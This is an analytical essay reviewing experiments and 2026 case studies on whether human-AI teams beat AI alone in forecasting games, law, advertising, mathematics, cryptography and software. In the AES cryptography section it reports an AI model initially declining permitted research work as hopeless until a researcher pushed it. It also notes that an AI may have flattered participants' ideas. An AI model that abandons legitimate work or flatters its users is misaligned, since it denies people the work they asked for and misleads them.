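The people advised by the language model did about 10 percent better than the language model alone, which was the better of the two baselines on average. The "human alone" baseline was unusually strong because those people had the formula's help. This doesn't inflate the result, since people with no help at all would probably have scored even lower.

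People helped by noticing things the language model had missed. In one game, some orders disappeared, but the formula kept counting them as stock in transit. The language model sometimes used this count uncorrected, while participants realised that the goods weren't coming and ordered more. In another game, participants ordered fewer blazers in summer than the language model recommended. The language model was capable of both kinds of reasoning, so people improved the results because they and the AI made different mistakes, not because they had a special human skill.

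For each game, Baek and colleagues estimated how much better people did with the AI than they would have done by working without it or leaving the job to it, whichever was better. They found a clear gain in one game. In the blazer game, where the AI did well alone, the estimate was slightly negative. In the game with the lost orders, it was positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The paper also estimates that at least 30 to 60 percent of players, depending on the game, did better with the AI than either they or the AI would have done alone. These minimums are probably too high because they come from the largest gap between two groups' score distributions, and chance alone tends to produce such a gap when each group has only about 20 people.

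The game is closer to a long-horizon task than image classification is, because early choices have delayed effects. But its goal, profit, was fixed from the start, so it wasn't ambiguous. When people gave only occasional strategic guidance, which is how many supporters of centaurs imagine a human directing a long project, the team did no better than the language model alone and perhaps slightly worse. Baek and colleagues think a stronger model or a better way of passing on the guidance might change that. They used light, fast models such as Gemini 3 Flash, and a stronger one might also have detected the lost orders without help.

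### Studies of lawyers and advertisements

In *The problem with ‘human in the loop’ AI?*, the Fortune journalist Kahn (2025) discussed two studies that seem to count against centaurs, but the original reports of those studies support a narrower conclusion.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared four AI products with lawyers on about 200 US legal research questions. Lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing who had written them. The AI products scored 74 to 78 percent, and the lawyers scored 69 percent. The study did not test lawyers using generative AI, so it does not show whether AI alone outperforms a lawyer who uses it.

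The lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question, which suggests where a lawyer might help. Vals AI attributes this to their ability to understand context, handle several jurisdictions and weigh sources against each other. The comparison may somewhat favor AI, because companies could withdraw their products before publication and at least one company was a customer of Vals AI. But the products had to answer in one attempt with no follow-up questions, which probably lowered their scores.

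The advertising study included a kind of human-AI team, in which AI modified ads made by humans. Lee, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Impact of Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* that ads created by AI outperformed those by human experts, but the modified ads did not. A later summary, NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox*, reports that fully AI-made ads got up to 19 percent more clicks. Clicks fell by 31.5 percent when viewers were told that AI had made an ad, so some of the advantage depends on viewers not knowing. Kahn wrote that the modified ads were less effective than purely human ones, but NYU Stern reported only that they showed no significant improvement.

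This is evidence against one kind of centaur, in which a person designs the ad and the AI has to work within that design. The researchers think this constraint limited what the AI could do. Kahn noted that the study didn't test the opposite order, in which the AI produces the ad and a human expert revises it.

The order in which the human and the AI work can matter a great deal. Kahn describes another study in which doctors worked with ChatGPT on diagnoses. The team did better than either alone when ChatGPT went first and the doctor gave a second opinion, but worse than ChatGPT alone when the doctor went first. So a poor result for one arrangement is weak evidence about how another would do, even with the same people and AI.

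### Choosing among ideas at Procter & Gamble

People who doubt that humans still produce better ideas than AI often argue that humans are better at choosing among ideas. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this claim in a one-day workshop with 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Participants worked on real product problems, alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. The experiment had no AI-only arm, so it can't show synergy.

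It did find that AI augmented people's work. Solutions from individuals with AI were 0.37 standard deviations better than those from individuals without AI, compared with 0.39 for pairs with AI and 0.24 for pairs without it. Adding a second person to someone who already had AI made almost no difference to average quality. The second person may have helped produce exceptional solutions, since about 15 percent of solutions from pairs with AI ranked in the top tenth, compared with about 8 percent from individuals with AI, but that difference falls just short of conventional statistical significance.

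Participants first wrote five ideas and then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50 percent of the time, while participants with AI did so about 37 percent of the time. A random choice would have been right 20 percent of the time, so participants with AI still showed some judgement, but less of it. Their final solutions were better anyway because they had better ideas to choose from.

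Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the AI may have flattered people's first ideas, or that people understood ideas less deeply when they developed them with AI. They conclude that human judgement is still valuable for choosing among ideas. The experiment supports this only weakly, because nobody asked an AI to choose among the same five ideas. Pairs without AI were also the best of four groups in an exploratory comparison, so their lead may be partly luck. If the result holds up, it also counts against centaurs, because people chose less well when they worked with AI.

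### How well the experiments fit the claim

The claim for centaurs is about long, ambiguous tasks, but few of these experiments tested anything similar. Most lasted about an hour, and even the Procter & Gamble workshop took only a day. This probably makes centaurs look worse than they would on longer work, because catching a mistake early saves little time on a short task. But short tasks can also make centaurs look better, because people don't have to follow thousands of lines of an AI system's work or stay alert for a month.

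The choice of tasks also biases these experiments against centaurs. Experimenters need a way to score the results, so they usually choose tasks with a stated goal. That prevents people from contributing as the hospital analyst did when she saw that the tool was measuring the wrong thing. The 2024 meta-analysis also had to leave out tasks that a human or an AI could not do alone, even if the two could do them together.

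Many participants were crowdworkers, people who do small online jobs for pay. AutoAnalysis found that crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, so human-AI teams might perform better in experiments with experts. But the 2024 meta-analysis found no significant difference in synergy between types of participants, and clinicians working with a stronger AI have also failed to beat it. Replacing crowdworkers with experts would probably help a little but not reverse the result.

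The age of the models has the opposite effect. Peer review takes months or years, so even AutoAnalysis mostly covers models weaker than today's. A stronger AI is more often better at the task than its human partner, and teams have done worst in those cases. Newer models may be better at explaining themselves or asking useful questions, but so far studies of generative AI show no sign that this has closed the gap.

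Experiments compare the team with whichever partner scored higher. When the partners are about equally good, the higher score is often partly luck, so the comparison is too strict and synergy looks rarer than it is. This bias is much smaller when the AI is far better than the human, so it can't explain most of the 0.54 loss in the 2024 meta-analysis. Studies that find synergy may also be easier to publish, which would have the opposite effect and make synergy look more common than it is.

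The bias from better models probably matters most in the long run, because it grows with every release, while the bias from short tasks will shrink as researchers run longer experiments. For short tasks with a clear goal, where the AI is already better, the evidence favours leaving the work to the AI. The evidence is much less informative about research and design. A trial on reproducing published research and CentaurEval, a test of human-AI teams on software tasks, come closer to the work that supporters of centaurs have in mind.

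## What do humans add to AI-assisted research?

A research project includes choosing a question, proposing ideas, carrying them out, checking the results and judging their importance. People may add a lot at one step and nothing at another. The best-documented cases from 2026 come from mathematics, computer science and cryptography, where a computer can often check the result. If the argument about chess is right, people should be least necessary in these fields, so whatever they still contribute there probably matters elsewhere too.

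### Choosing a question

In most of these cases, the question was well known long before anyone gave it to an AI system. In December 2026, Google DeepMind published a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which dates from 1984. Whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, but this rule fails in some larger number systems, and the class group measures how badly it fails. Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted statistical patterns in these groups. The new proof shows that one part of them, the 5-torsion, has an average size of exactly 2 across imaginary quadratic fields, a family of such number systems. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that Cogentic, a system of many cooperating AI agents, made the discovery under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

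In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding a network's minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point. Its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices. Computer scientists had wanted such an algorithm for decades.

Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a project in 2024 to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Anthropic says that one of its researchers, Tianyi Peng, tested whether its AI system Claude could make progress on the translation, and that Claude finished it in 11 days.

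The other two cases also began with public targets. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and the government publishes such candidates so that people will look for flaws. The search for elliptic curves of high rank had a leaderboard. An elliptic curve is the graph of an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate its infinite families of solutions in fractions. The record, set in 2024, was a curve of rank at least 29.

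A person can pose any of these questions to an AI system in one sentence. Choosing well from a list of open problems takes some taste, but mathematicians compiled the list over many years, and an AI system can read it too.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview at first would not work on breaking AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, because it considered progress impossible. A researcher told it that models tend to give up on such problems and need a good amount of prompting. Claude then rewrote its own instructions to look for new ideas and found some that helped against a version of AES with 6 rounds of scrambling instead of the full 10. The researcher suggested trying 7 rounds and, over the next three days, sent only three more substantive messages, telling Claude to stop looking for easy attacks, to keep the same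 target and to find something worth publishing. Claude eventually found an attack on the 7-round version that was 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one.

These messages made a difference, but they contained no cryptography. They told the AI how ambitious to be, which Anthropic could have put in the first instruction. In a fair comparison, a fully autonomous system would get the same encouragement. The researcher showed some judgement in refusing to believe that the problem was hopeless, but one success is little evidence that people are good at this, since researchers who push an AI system for a week and get nothing rarely publish their prompts.

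### Proposing ideas

AI systems supplied most of the new ideas in these cases. Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that the main ideas of their algorithm came entirely from GPT-6.2 Astra. Mythos effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys by finding a symmetry in the mathematical structure behind the scheme. Earlier work had shown that such a symmetry would allow an attack, but nobody knew whether anyone could find one. The person running the project had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

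For Cohen–Lenstra, the agents found a simpler way to describe the objects they had to count. The 5-torsion consists of elements x with 5x = 0. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), explains that the agents replaced this equation with a linked pair,

2x = y and 2y = −x.

Together, these two equations give 4x = −x, so 5x = 0. Each is only about as complicated as the equations for 3-torsion, which mathematicians had understood since 1971. The pair was still hard to count, and the agents needed methods from ergodic theory, a distant field, to show that the remaining errors cancelled. Pagano understood the central idea only after the agents had finished the proof.

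Ideas sometimes came out of conversations between researchers and a model. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), another paper on spanning trees, includes a disclosure that credits the ideas behind its two main theorems to discussions with GPT-6 Astra. A disclosure like this can't show who contributed what, and the people involved may not know.

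In *Perfect Forms and Torsion Bounds in Algebraic K-Theory* (2026), a mathematician had already finished the proof and was using ChatGPT to improve the English and discuss the results. The model suggested a formula the mathematician had not known, Solomon's identity, which made the main bound considerably tighter. This is a clear case of augmentation, and because the human's version came first, we can see how much the AI improved it. Nobody asked the AI to prove the whole result alone, so we can't tell whether there was synergy.

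The record rank for elliptic curves depended on an older human idea. In 2006 Noam Elkies of Harvard found that slicing a certain surface in the right way produces curves of high rank. In August 2026 Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell, working with Claude, announced curves of rank at least 30 and then 31. Several groups, one of which includes Elkies, have since found three curves of rank at least 32. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that all the new curves came from his technique, and quotes the mathematician Andrej Dujella as saying that a human constructed the essential geometric object "two decades ago".

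Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem likewise followed a published simplification of Wiles's argument. The central ideas in both projects came from people who had published them years before, so any AI system can now use them without a human partner. The reliance on Elkies therefore shows how much AI depends on past human research, but not whether AI does better with a human partner today.

### Carrying out the work

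Anthropic says that people in the Fermat project wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond a one-line statement of the theorem. Dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines. Peng occasionally set priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish one of Mazur's theorems soon.

Peng's larger contribution was Prove2Me, a software platform that his group at Columbia University had designed. In the first attempts, the agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped cooperating effectively. The project succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me. The platform maps which theorems depend on which others, so that agents can see what to prove next and many can work at once. It also separates each theorem's statement from its proof, which saves computing time, and describes every theorem in plain language so that agents can find and reuse it.

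This is real capability, and it came from people who understood how large projects fail. But the platform, like a published idea, remains useful without its designers. Anthropic's researchers later used it with three ordinary consumer subscriptions to Claude, and in three days the agents produced a checked proof of another major theorem, on writing odd numbers as sums of three primes.

The researcher on the HAWK project gave similar help by advising the agents on how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use. In Cogentic, software does most of the management that a person did for Mythos. A coordinating program divides a problem among several agents, and a permanent ledger records both the intermediate results that have passed review and the approaches that failed.

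Agents can also catch each other's mistakes. One of the agents working on HAWK dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, but a second found a way to use it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. People hope the human in a centaur will rescue good ideas in the same way when the AI gives up on them too early.

### Checking the results

People now spend much of their time checking the AI's work. Claude took about a week to devise its attack on AES, but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was right. They weren't cryptographers, and they and their colleagues spent several hundred hours learning enough to validate the attack and write the paper. The attack on HAWK was much easier to check because they could run it and see whether it worked.

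In *Classification of torsion of elliptic curves over sextic fields* (2026), a mathematician reports that GPT-6.1 Sol produced almost all the mathematics and that Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed it, repeated the computations and wrote a draft. The mathematician then went through the paper line by line, rewrote most of it and took full responsibility for it. AI systems have also produced proofs for the next four cases of the same problem, which are on hold until the mathematician has understood and verified them.

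The same thing is happening with OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim in computer science about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to some problems. Aaronson (2026) writes in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category* that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, spent nearly all her time for several weeks trying to understand the proof. She has worked on the conjecture since about 2009, and she studied the proof with GPT-6 Astra and other experts, including Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture.

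Checking improves a result only if it leads to a correction. If the AES attack was right all along, the month of checking did not change it, though it gave other people good reason to believe it. That is valuable, but it is more like the hospital analyst signing off on a finished tool than discovering that the tool was counting the wrong thing. Khanna, Putterman and Song verified the AI's argument and also made it simpler and clearer.

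About a year earlier, checking often did lead to corrections. OpenAI describes how the mathematician Ryu worked with GPT-5 on a problem that he and others had failed to solve years before. The model suggested approaches he hadn't thought of, but he kept finding mistakes in its reasoning and had to steer it. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) presented case studies from several sciences, noted the human input each one needed, and still described expert oversight as essential in places.

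Cogentic now does much of this itself. One group of AI reviewers looks for faults in each draft, and another compares drafts to find shared blind spots. Both groups treat every step as wrong until it is proved. Finally, the system translates its main theorems into Lean and checks them there.

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes its stated conclusion, but not that the conclusion is the one people wanted. A small slip in the statement could leave a flawless proof of something else. This was easy to rule out for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the statement is one line long and Lean's main library already had its own version to compare. When a theorem rests on many new definitions, somebody has to read them and decide whether they mean what they should.

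### Judging importance

Buzzard reviewed Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and told Anthropic it was an extraordinary achievement in formalization. But he also said we learn nothing about mathematics from it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. These judgements are compatible because mathematicians already knew the theorem was true, but they learned that AI can now check very long proofs.

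The elliptic curves are a better example of why such judgements matter. Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank* set the search as a challenge for AI, in the hope that a system would succeed only by finding a useful new idea. Claude and its partners met the challenge in full without one. A computer can easily verify that a curve has rank at least 30, but it took people who knew why the record was interesting to see that the new curves made no progress on the main question, whether ranks have a limit. Blair Butler of the University of Sydney, who helped find one of the rank-32 curves, thinks answering that question would take a new idea.

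An AI system might have said this too if it had known more about what people wanted. The importance of a result depends partly on what a community of researchers cares about, and people can describe those interests in a brief. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, by a group at Google DeepMind, suggests recording a result's mathematical significance separately from how much of it AI produced, and leaving the details of the scale to mathematicians.

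Pagano's work shows how a judgement about importance can lead to more results. After digesting the agents' proof, he picked out the part that looked general and turned it into a method that applies to every odd prime, not only 5. He gave the method to the agents, which used it to find a new proof of the 1971 theorem about 3-torsion and to show that a positive proportion of quadratic fields have a class number (the size of the class group) divisible by 3. A second DeepMind system, Aletheia 2, used the method to improve the known bound for 7-torsion.

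Of everything people did in these cases, Pagano's contribution comes closest to what supporters of centaurs have in mind. He saw what mattered in a finished result and changed the direction of the work. His share is uncertain, though, because Aletheia 2 also helped digest the proof and formulate the general method.

### Why the cases can't measure what a person added

The marginal value of a human is the difference between what the team achieved and what the same AI would have achieved alone with the same brief and budget. None of these cases tested the AI alone, so we know only what the team achieved. To find out what Pagano added, DeepMind would have had to run its agents on the same problem without him, preferably several times, since a single run can succeed or fail by luck.

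*Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, a week before the Cohen–Lenstra papers, Google posted six papers that Cogentic had written with no human involvement beyond the initial prompt. One of them gives a faster proven method for factoring whole numbers, improving on the previous best proven result, from 1992. So Cogentic can do important work without a mathematician. But these were different problems, and they may have suited the system better, so they don't show whether Pagano's involvement sped up the Cohen–Lenstra proof, made no difference or slowed it down.

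In two of the cases, results can be compared before and after human input. Claude made no progress on AES until a researcher encouraged it, and the Fermat agents failed until they had Prove2Me. These cases are better evidence that human input mattered, but the later runs also had more computing time and could build on earlier work. About 7 percent of the substantive lines in the final Fermat proof came from the failed attempts. The human input was a few sentences of encouragement for AES and a piece of software for Fermat, and an autonomous system could have both from the start.

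Published cases look better than a typical project because companies announce their successes, while a team that spent three months correcting an AI system's mistakes without reaching a theorem has no result to announce. The same selection affects reports of autonomous work, so it is hard to say which way it biases the comparison between human-AI teams and autonomous systems.

The particular person may also matter less than the published accounts suggest. Scientific American reports that Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, sent a friend a new proof in quantum cryptography, and that the friend learned of another proof of the same result in a meeting that day. Both teams had used AI, and both submitted papers the same day. If the AI did most of the work, simultaneous discoveries should become common, because anyone who asks the same question will get a similar answer. But scientists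 made simultaneous discoveries long before AI, so one case is weak evidence.

A proper experiment would be expensive but possible. The HAWK attack cost about $100,000 in computing, so ten runs, five with a researcher and five without, would cost about $1 million. The results would be easy to score because anyone can test whether an attack works. However, five runs on each side would be enough to detect only a very large difference.

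### The reproducibility trial

One experiment on research work includes something close to an AI-only arm. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to rerun the original code of a published study in economics, political science or psychology and reproduce selected results, look for errors in the code and data, and propose two robustness checks, which are extra analyses that test whether a conclusion depends on the authors' choices.

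The 33 human-only teams couldn't use AI. The 35 AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked. In the 35 AI-led teams, people had promised not to read the article, code or data themselves. They passed the material to ChatGPT and followed its guidance.

| Result | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
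| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

The AI-assisted teams did far better than the AI-led ones, so human involvement added a great deal. But they did no better than people without AI, and found fewer than half as many major errors, so there was no augmentation and therefore no synergy. This reverses the usual pattern in the experiments, where human-AI teams outperform people alone but not AI alone. A journal that wanted the most reliable check in 2024 should have used people without ChatGPT.

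The AI-led teams came closest to the others in proposing robustness checks. They fell furthest behind in finding major errors, catching about a seventh as many as the human-only teams. This fits the cases from mathematics, where AI contributed most of the ideas and people spent their time checking. It may also explain why the AI-assisted teams did worse than people alone. A major error often lies in how the original researchers built a variable or merged two datasets, and someone who hands the code to ChatGPT may not read it closely enough to notice. Brodeur and colleagues also suggest that people may have felt less responsible for the result when they had AI.

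The main reason not to apply these numbers today is that the teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, between February and November 2024. These models could run code in Python, but the studies used Stata and R, so when ChatGPT's own attempt failed, a person had to run its code and report back. Participants described long rounds of debugging and hallucinated reasoning. An AI system in 2026 can run code on its own for days, as Mythos did when it worked on HAWK. Brodeur and colleagues consider 37 percent a lower bound on what a well-designed autonomous system could do.

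The task also differs from the research that centaurs are supposed to be good at. Rerunning existing code has an exact answer, and the organisers had already reproduced every result with only small adjustments. Looking for errors is more open-ended, but the teams had a day at most. Participants became co-authors on the paper however well they did, so some may not have tried very hard.

A newer test shows how much AI systems working alone had improved by February 2026, but it included no human or mixed teams. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier version of Aletheia 2 solved six of ten problems from mathematical research without help, by the majority judgement of experts. Learning what people add now would require repeating the reproducibility trial with current agents and letting the AI-led arm run without anyone carrying messages.

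### Research that nobody can test

All this evidence comes from work that can be checked in some way. In a 2025 essay on whether AI can safely automate research into AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes such work from what he calls conceptual research. Conceptual research can't be tested by running an experiment or checking a proof, so people have to evaluate the arguments directly. It includes most philosophy and much of the thinking about which risks a new technology will bring.

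Most projects involve both kinds. A proof about class groups can be checked formally, but no program can decide which patterns in class groups are worth ten years of a mathematician's work. The hospital analyst's objection to the waiting-time tool was also conceptual, since a tool that counts transfers as new arrivals could pass every test its designers wrote. She could settle the matter quickly by pointing to one patient whose wait the tool had miscounted. In much conceptual research, disagreements continue because nobody can produce such an example.

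Some conceptual judgements are later tested indirectly. Pagano judged that part of the agents' proof would work as a general method, and three further results soon showed he was right. But a proposal for governing AI systems that don't exist yet may not be tested until it is too late to use the result.

The lack of a way to check answers in conceptual research is a problem for people as well as machines, though it is often given as the reason human judgement matters most there. People are not especially reliable even where the truth eventually comes out. HAWK went through two years of expert review before Mythos found the weakness. In the reproducibility trial, teams missed about 85 percent of the errors the organisers already knew about, and the human-only teams, who did best, still missed most of them. The participants were trained researchers who had the code and a full day to look.

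We know about those failures only because somebody could find the answer another way. In conceptual research, a person who accepts a bad argument may never learn that it was bad, so she has little chance to develop trustworthy intuition. Even in mathematics, where a proof is either valid or not, experts were divided on one of the six problems that Aletheia solved. We should expect more disagreement about arguments that have no rules of validity.

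None of this means that AI systems judge conceptual work better. An unreliable person could still improve a team if the AI is also unreliable but goes wrong on different arguments. It is hard to know whether their mistakes differ. Developers can train an AI system on the results when a computer can check its answers, but otherwise they have to rely more on what people wrote and which answers people preferred, so the system may learn to accept the same bad arguments that people do. A human partner would then add little, because she would approve the AI's mistakes.

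In the AES project, Claude gave up partly because AES is the most studied cipher of its type. Most cryptographers would have given the same reason, but a researcher who was not a cryptographer told Claude to continue. They disagreed about whether the problem was worth attempting, which is a conceptual judgement, and the disagreement ended only because Claude found an attack that people could check.

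Researchers could study such judgements as Brodeur and colleagues studied code, by planting known flaws in conceptual arguments and counting how many a person, an AI system, and the two together find. This would measure only the ability to notice flaws that somebody already understands, and the most damaging mistakes in conceptual research may be the ones that everybody shares.

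## What do humans add to software design and long projects?

Running a program shows only whether it behaves as somebody expected, although being able to run it makes software look easier to judge than conceptual research. The hospital's waiting-time tool could have behaved as expected while counting the wrong thing. Design means working out the requirements and how the parts of the program should fit together, whereas coding means writing a program that meets those requirements.

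People who order software rarely state everything they need, partly because they haven't thought of it yet. Design choices also affect one another. For example, how a program stores its data determines which features will be easy to add later. A bad choice can go unnoticed for months, until a rare case comes up or somebody asks for a feature it rules out, and by then a lot of other code depends on it.

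AI agents have had trouble with software design and long projects. When Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had to keep extending their own programs, both let the structure decay. Claude copied and pasted code that it should have reused, while Codex added too many layers of abstraction. *ProjDevBench* (2026), which tested six coding agents on building projects, found that they often departed from the specification and mishandled unusual cases.

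### A booking system

Suppose a community centre orders an online booking system for its rooms. The manager's brief covers prices, opening hours and the look of the calendar, but not what should happen when two people book the same room for the same time. The system could refuse the second booking, start a waiting list, or accept both and leave the staff to sort it out.

An AI system doesn't need a human partner to settle who gets the room, because it can ask the manager. She answers that whoever pays first gets it. Her answer is information about what she wants, so it can go into the brief.

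Her answer doesn't cover the case where two people are paying at the same moment. The usual solution is to hold the room for a few minutes while the first person enters their card details. An AI system trained on descriptions of many booking systems would probably do this without being asked, so a human partner would add nothing.

The choir is a harder problem. It has used the main hall every Tuesday evening for twenty years without booking, because everybody at the centre knows it will be there. The manager doesn't think of this as a booking, so she doesn't mention it, and the new system lets someone book the hall for a birthday party on a Tuesday evening. A designer who had spent a morning in the office would have seen "choir" pencilled on the wall calendar and contributed that fact. The AI could have learned it by asking whether anyone uses the rooms without booking, but it would have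 had to think of that question.

The main hall also has a folding partition, and the centre rents it out either whole or as Hall A and Hall B. The brief lists the three as separate rooms. A program built directly from this list will allow a double booking, with one person booking the main hall while another books Hall A. To prevent this, the program has to store the space each booking occupies, not just the room's name. This change takes an hour in the first week. After the launch, it would also mean changing the invoices, prices and cancellation rules that depend on the old list.

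Asking the manager what she wants doesn't solve this problem, because she has already said she wants no double bookings. Somebody has to look at the list of rooms and see that it will cause double bookings. A human partner could contribute that judgement, though an AI might spot the problem too.

### CentaurEval

Most coding benchmarks state the task completely, so they can't show who is better at noticing gaps in it. To create such gaps in *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2026) took ordinary programming problems and added vague requirements, diagrams that the program had to follow, poorly documented old code, or rules specific to one business. They also added tedious work that is slow to do by hand. Participants had an hour for each task, and a solution counted only if it passed every hidden test, including tests of speed and memory use.

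The 45 participants were students and recent graduates in computing who regularly used coding agents. Each did two tasks without AI and two with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, running Claude Sonnet 4. In the AI-only condition, Copilot attempted 450 tasks from the same templates with no human input. In a fourth condition, a researcher stepped in when a procedural failure stopped Copilot, but did not help with the task itself.

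| Who did the work | Tasks passed | Share of tests passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 0.67% | 19.2% |
| AI with procedural help | 2.89% | 30.1% |
| Human alone | 18.89% | 33.5% |
| Human with AI | 31.11% | 50.3% |

The AI rows are for Claude Sonnet 4, the best of five models. The other four, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each passed at most 0.22 percent of the tasks alone.

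The team achieved synergy, but Luo and colleagues had selected tasks that AI does badly on its own. They kept a type of task only if a baseline model solved at most 5 percent of 20 samples and several other leading models each solved at most 10 percent of 10 samples. Any team with a competent programmer would probably beat an AI on these tasks. The tedious parts and the time limit also held back the people working without AI. Luo and colleagues did this deliberately because they wanted tasks that need collaboration. Their experiment therefore shows that synergy exists in programming, but not how common it is in programmers' ordinary work.

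The gain over people alone is also imprecise, despite being reported to two decimal places. It comes from 28 passes in 90 attempts, compared with 17 in 90. The difference is statistically significant, but the true gain could be much smaller or larger than 12 points.

People were the stronger partner here, so this isn't an example of a weaker human improving a stronger AI. The 2024 meta-analysis also found synergy when people were stronger. The last column shows that the gap between the two was smaller than the pass rates suggest, because a solution that failed a single test failed the whole task. With procedural help, the AI passed almost as large a share of the tests as people did, and slightly more on tasks of medium difficulty.

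The AI contributed ideas as well as code. About half of the participants, including 12 of the 15 best performers, said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach that the AI proposed, such as another algorithm or software library.

The study tested the five models available in Copilot's agent mode in July 2025, which did not include GPT-5. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that whether a task needs a human depends on the model, and they released the 450 tasks so that others can test newer models. Current agents would probably pass far more than 0.67 percent. But teams using those agents would probably do better too, so someone would have to measure both the agents alone and the teams again to find out whether people still add anything.

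### A two-week programming contest

CentaurEval's tasks were ambiguous but short. In 2022, the Japanese company AtCoder held a two-week contest with an exact goal. The problem, called RectJoin, starts with some marked dots on a grid. A program may mark a new dot wherever it would complete a rectangle with three existing ones, and dots far from the centre are worth more. Nobody knows the best possible score, so contestants kept submitting better programs until time ran out. They worked without modern coding agents, which were not yet widely available.

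In 2026, researchers gave the same problem to two agents, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Each agent made five 24-hour runs, in which it could submit programs, see the scores and revise its work. If an agent stopped early, the researchers resumed the same session. They compared the agents' progress with that of contestants who had finished in the top 10 and the top 50.

An agent whose best score rises over time may be learning from its mistakes, or it may just be trying again and getting lucky. To tell these apart, the researchers used repeated sampling as a baseline. Imagine a player with no memory who makes independent attempts and keeps the best one. If one such player has made a attempts and an equally good one has made b, every attempt is equally likely to be the best of all, so the first player wins with probability

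a / (a + b).

A player with twice as many attempts therefore wins two times out of three, a lead of about 120 Elo points. The lead is the same for 20 attempts against 10 as for 2,000 against 1,000, so under repeated sampling each doubling of effort adds about 120 points. A player who gains more than this per doubling is using the extra effort better than repeated sampling would, while one who gains less would do better to start afresh each time.

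Both agents improved quickly in the first few hours but had levelled off by the end of the day, when they were gaining less than they would have from repeated sampling. The top contestants improved more slowly at first but kept going for days, gained more per doubling than the repeated-sampling baseline, and finished far ahead.

RectJoin has a fixed goal and an exact score, so the agents had all the feedback they needed, but they still ran out of ways to improve. This is some evidence against the argument that AI should overtake people first where results are checkable. Long projects may be hard for AI even when nothing about them is ambiguous.

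However, the comparison favours the humans in one respect. The researchers counted every run by the agents but picked contestants by their final position. Somebody who got stuck on the third day was unlikely to finish in the top 10, so steady improvement looks more typical of people than it is. The agents also had one day and the contestants fourteen. A curve that is flat after a day will probably stay flat for a while, but an agent might still find a new approach on the fifth day. The experiment had no mixed team, so it can't show synergy. It does suggest how a team might work, with the agent making the quick early gains and a person taking over when it stalls.

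Newer systems have done much better in shorter contests of the same kind. In 2025 the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak narrowly beat an OpenAI model over ten hours in the finals of AtCoder's world tour. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), the organisers chose a problem meant to help humans for the 2026 finals, but OpenAI still won easily. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that an OpenAI system also solved all five problems in the other division, where answers are simply right or wrong. The 2026 finals lasted two days, so they don't show who would win over two weeks, but they are a good reason not to assume that today's agents would stall where Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 did.

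### How far agents get alone

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. So agents can now do some work that would take a skilled person more than three working days, although a model with a 27-hour horizon still fails at half the tasks of that length.

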